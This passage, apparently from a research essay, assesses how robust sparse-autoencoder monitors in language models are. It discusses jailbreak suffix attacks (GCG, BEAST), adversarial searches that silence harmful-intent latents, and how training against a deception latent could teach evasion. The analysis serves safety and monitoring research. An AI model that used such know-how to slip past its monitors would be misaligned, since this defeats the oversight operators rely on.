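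None of this involves an adversary, as Fomin notes. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) found a direction for harmful intent in 12 models, but left open whether it holds up under attack. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have run the one-token search with the same budget against both an SAE readout and a raw probe. A separate classifier that reads the text instead of the activations may be a better alternative to both. In the study by Mishra and colleagues, one such classifier, Llama Guard 3, caught 40% of harmful prompts, while the best probe on activations at the end of the request caught 36% at the same false-alarm rate.

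The claim that operators should replace SAEs with something else depends on this last premise, which has no direct support. Even without that premise, it seems right on present evidence that an operator shouldn't rely on an SAE readout alone against users who want to evade it and can download the model. This narrower claim doesn't extend to a filter for personal data, or to a lab that searches its own training transcripts for signs of deception, because no user is trying to hide anything from those monitors.

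### A model that resists attacks better with an SAE inside

*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (April 2026) appears to support the opposite conclusion. The researchers inserted a public SAE into one middle layer of each model, so that every later layer worked from the SAE's reconstruction, and left the weights unchanged. They tested three sizes of Gemma 2, two Llama 3 models and Mistral 7B.

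They then tried to make each model answer roughly 218 harmful requests, using two attacks that append a suffix of tokens to the request. GCG uses gradients to find the suffix, and BEAST searches without them. Both could target the model and SAE together. The abstract reports up to a fivefold reduction in successful attacks. For GCG, the median success rate over the six models was 55.0% without the SAE and 19.05% with it. For BEAST, the medians were 19.35% and 9.7%.

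These medians compare each system under the suffixes made for it. For two of the models, though, the suffixes made for the combined system worked less well than the plain request. With the SAE inserted, Llama 3.1 8B answered 26.1% of harmful requests that had no suffix and 14.2% of those with one. An adversary would simply leave the suffix out. It is fairer to take the highest rate found under any of the study's three conditions, which were no suffix, a suffix made for the unmodified model and a suffix made for the combined system:

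| Model | Highest rate, unmodified | Highest rate, with SAE | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 53.2% | 23.9% | 2.2-fold |
| Gemma 2 9B | 77.3% | 38.1% | 2.0-fold |
| Gemma 2 27B | 74.8% | 41.5% | 1.8-fold |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.5% | 26.1% | 1.9-fold |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43.1% | 18.1% | 2.4-fold |
| Mistral 7B | 53.2% | 16.1% | 3.3-fold |

The SAE still roughly halved the success of GCG. On 1,500 ready-made jailbreak prompts, the benefit depended on the judging method. The average success rate fell from 23.2% to 16.0% according to one classifier and from 44.8% to 41.4% according to another. A check for refusal phrases showed no improvement.

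Sparser SAEs gave more protection. In Gemma 2 9B, suffixes made for the unmodified model succeeded 0.9% of the time with an average of 11 active latents, 14.4% with 68 and 21.2% with 310. SAEs at earlier layers also gave more protection. The rate was 0.9% with the SAE at layer 5, 13.9% at layer 20 and 51.4% at layer 35, compared with 77.3% without an SAE. The researchers recommend middle layers, because an SAE placed too early in Gemma or too late in Llama made the model more likely to answer harmful requests that had no suffix.

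All of these sparsity and layer figures come from suffixes prepared without the SAE, so they don't show how the settings would fare against an adversary who knows about it. When the researchers tripled the length of the search, suffixes made for the unmodified model still did no better against the combined system. But for Llama, the longer search raised the success of suffixes made for the combined system from 24% to 64% on the unmodified model. A determined adversary might therefore do better than the table suggests.

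Some of the resistance may also come from damage to the model. Ahlers and colleagues found that unaltered SAEs cut Llama 3.1 8B's coding success by more than two thirds, and a model that answers everything badly will also give fewer useful answers to harmful requests. The size of this effect is unknown because the April study used a different SAE for this model and measured normal behaviour by the replies to harmful requests without a suffix.

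Li and colleagues test whether a reader of the code gets the same list of latents after an edit. The April study tests whether the model gives a harmful answer when its later layers receive only what the code preserves. An SAE can do badly on one test and well on the other, so the April study doesn't contradict the finding that latents are fragile.

The two results may have a common cause. Suppose an edit pushes a latent for pathogens below its threshold. If the SAE only reads the activations, the monitor misses the topic while the model still has the information and can answer. If the SAE is part of the model, the later layers also lose that latent's contribution, so the answer may get worse and the same flip acts as a defence. This is a conjecture, since nobody appears to have measured both effects on the same prompts, but it fits the finding that sparser SAEs, which discard more, protect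 better.

The researchers also compared the strongest latents on different texts and concluded that attack suffixes converge on a shared set. The suffixes had a Jaccard similarity of 0.36 with one another and 0.09 with random text. But random texts had a similarity of 0.33 with one another, so the suffixes are hardly more alike than random texts are. Suffixes do seem to activate different latents from random text, and a monitor might be able to use that difference if it also holds against ordinary prompts.

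### Worst-case figures in research without an adversary

The opposite mistake is to reject an SAE for research because a search can break it. Suppose a sociologist wants to know what share of 10,000 forum posts ask for medical advice, and a latent is active on 1,000 of them. On a hand-labelled sample, it is active on 80% of the posts that ask for advice and 2% of the others. If p is the true share, then:

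0.10 = 0.80 · p + 0.02 · (1 − p)

This gives p = 0.08/0.78, or 10.3%. The latent misses a fifth of the relevant posts, but the estimate is still good because the sociologist can measure the steady miss rate and correct for it. The calculation doesn't include how often a one-token search can suppress the latent, because the people who wrote the posts weren't trying to evade it.

A worst-case figure can also favour the wrong SAE. Suppose a latent in SAE A misses 5% of ordinary wordings and a search silences it 90% of the time, while the corresponding latent in SAE B misses 25% and a search silences it 50% of the time. By the formula for the overall miss rate, A is better when fewer than a third of the relevant texts come from people searching for a way around the latent. No texts in the sociologist's forum come from such people, so A is the better choice there even though B has the better worst-case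 figure.

Average sensitivity is the right measure here, but the average has to cover the latents and texts being studied. Huang and colleagues found a large gap in sensitivity between common and rare latents, so someone studying a rare topic needs the figure for rare ones. That figure also has to come from the SAE in use, because sensitivity can change with training. In their smallest dictionary, the sensitivity of rare latents was 0.802 after 200,000 training tokens and 0.650 after 10 million.

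If the latent catches 90% of older people's requests but 60% of teenagers' because the two groups word them differently, the raw counts will differ even if both groups ask equally often. To compare the groups, the sociologist would have to measure the share of requests the latent catches in each.

The worst case becomes relevant again if someone trains a model to keep a latent inactive, for example by penalising the model whenever a latent for deception is active. Training is then a search for ways to avoid activating the latent, even though no person intends to deceive anyone.

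### What a robustness claim must state

A claim that an SAE is or isn't robust is checkable only if whoever makes it gives enough detail for someone else to repeat the test and to judge whether it fits their own use. For the insurer's monitor, the details might be:

| Item | Example | What a reader can't judge without it |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary | A customer who wants an answer without the nurse | Whether the average or the worst case applies |
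| Access | The model's weights, but not the SAE's | Whether real customers could do this |
| Budget | Up to three changed tokens, and the chatbot must still answer the original request | Whether the latent was right to change |
| Token position | Every token of the customer's message | Whether the monitor would have missed the request |
| Set of latents | The one latent that triggers the call, chosen before the test | Whether a low flip rate comes from counting thousands of inactive latents |
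| Baseline | The same search against a probe on raw activations | Whether another monitor would do better |
| Search effort | 2,000 candidate edits at each position, keeping the best result | Whether a low success rate reflects a strong SAE or a weak search |
| Held fixed | The deployed weights at their deployed precision, with the SAE only reading | Whether the SAE or the model caused the change |

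Li and colleagues give most of these details, including the number of candidates and the rule for choosing latents. The main gap is the baseline. The April study gives the length of its suffixes and search, but it needs a test of ordinary tasks with the SAE inserted, because the model's abilities can change even when its weights are fixed.
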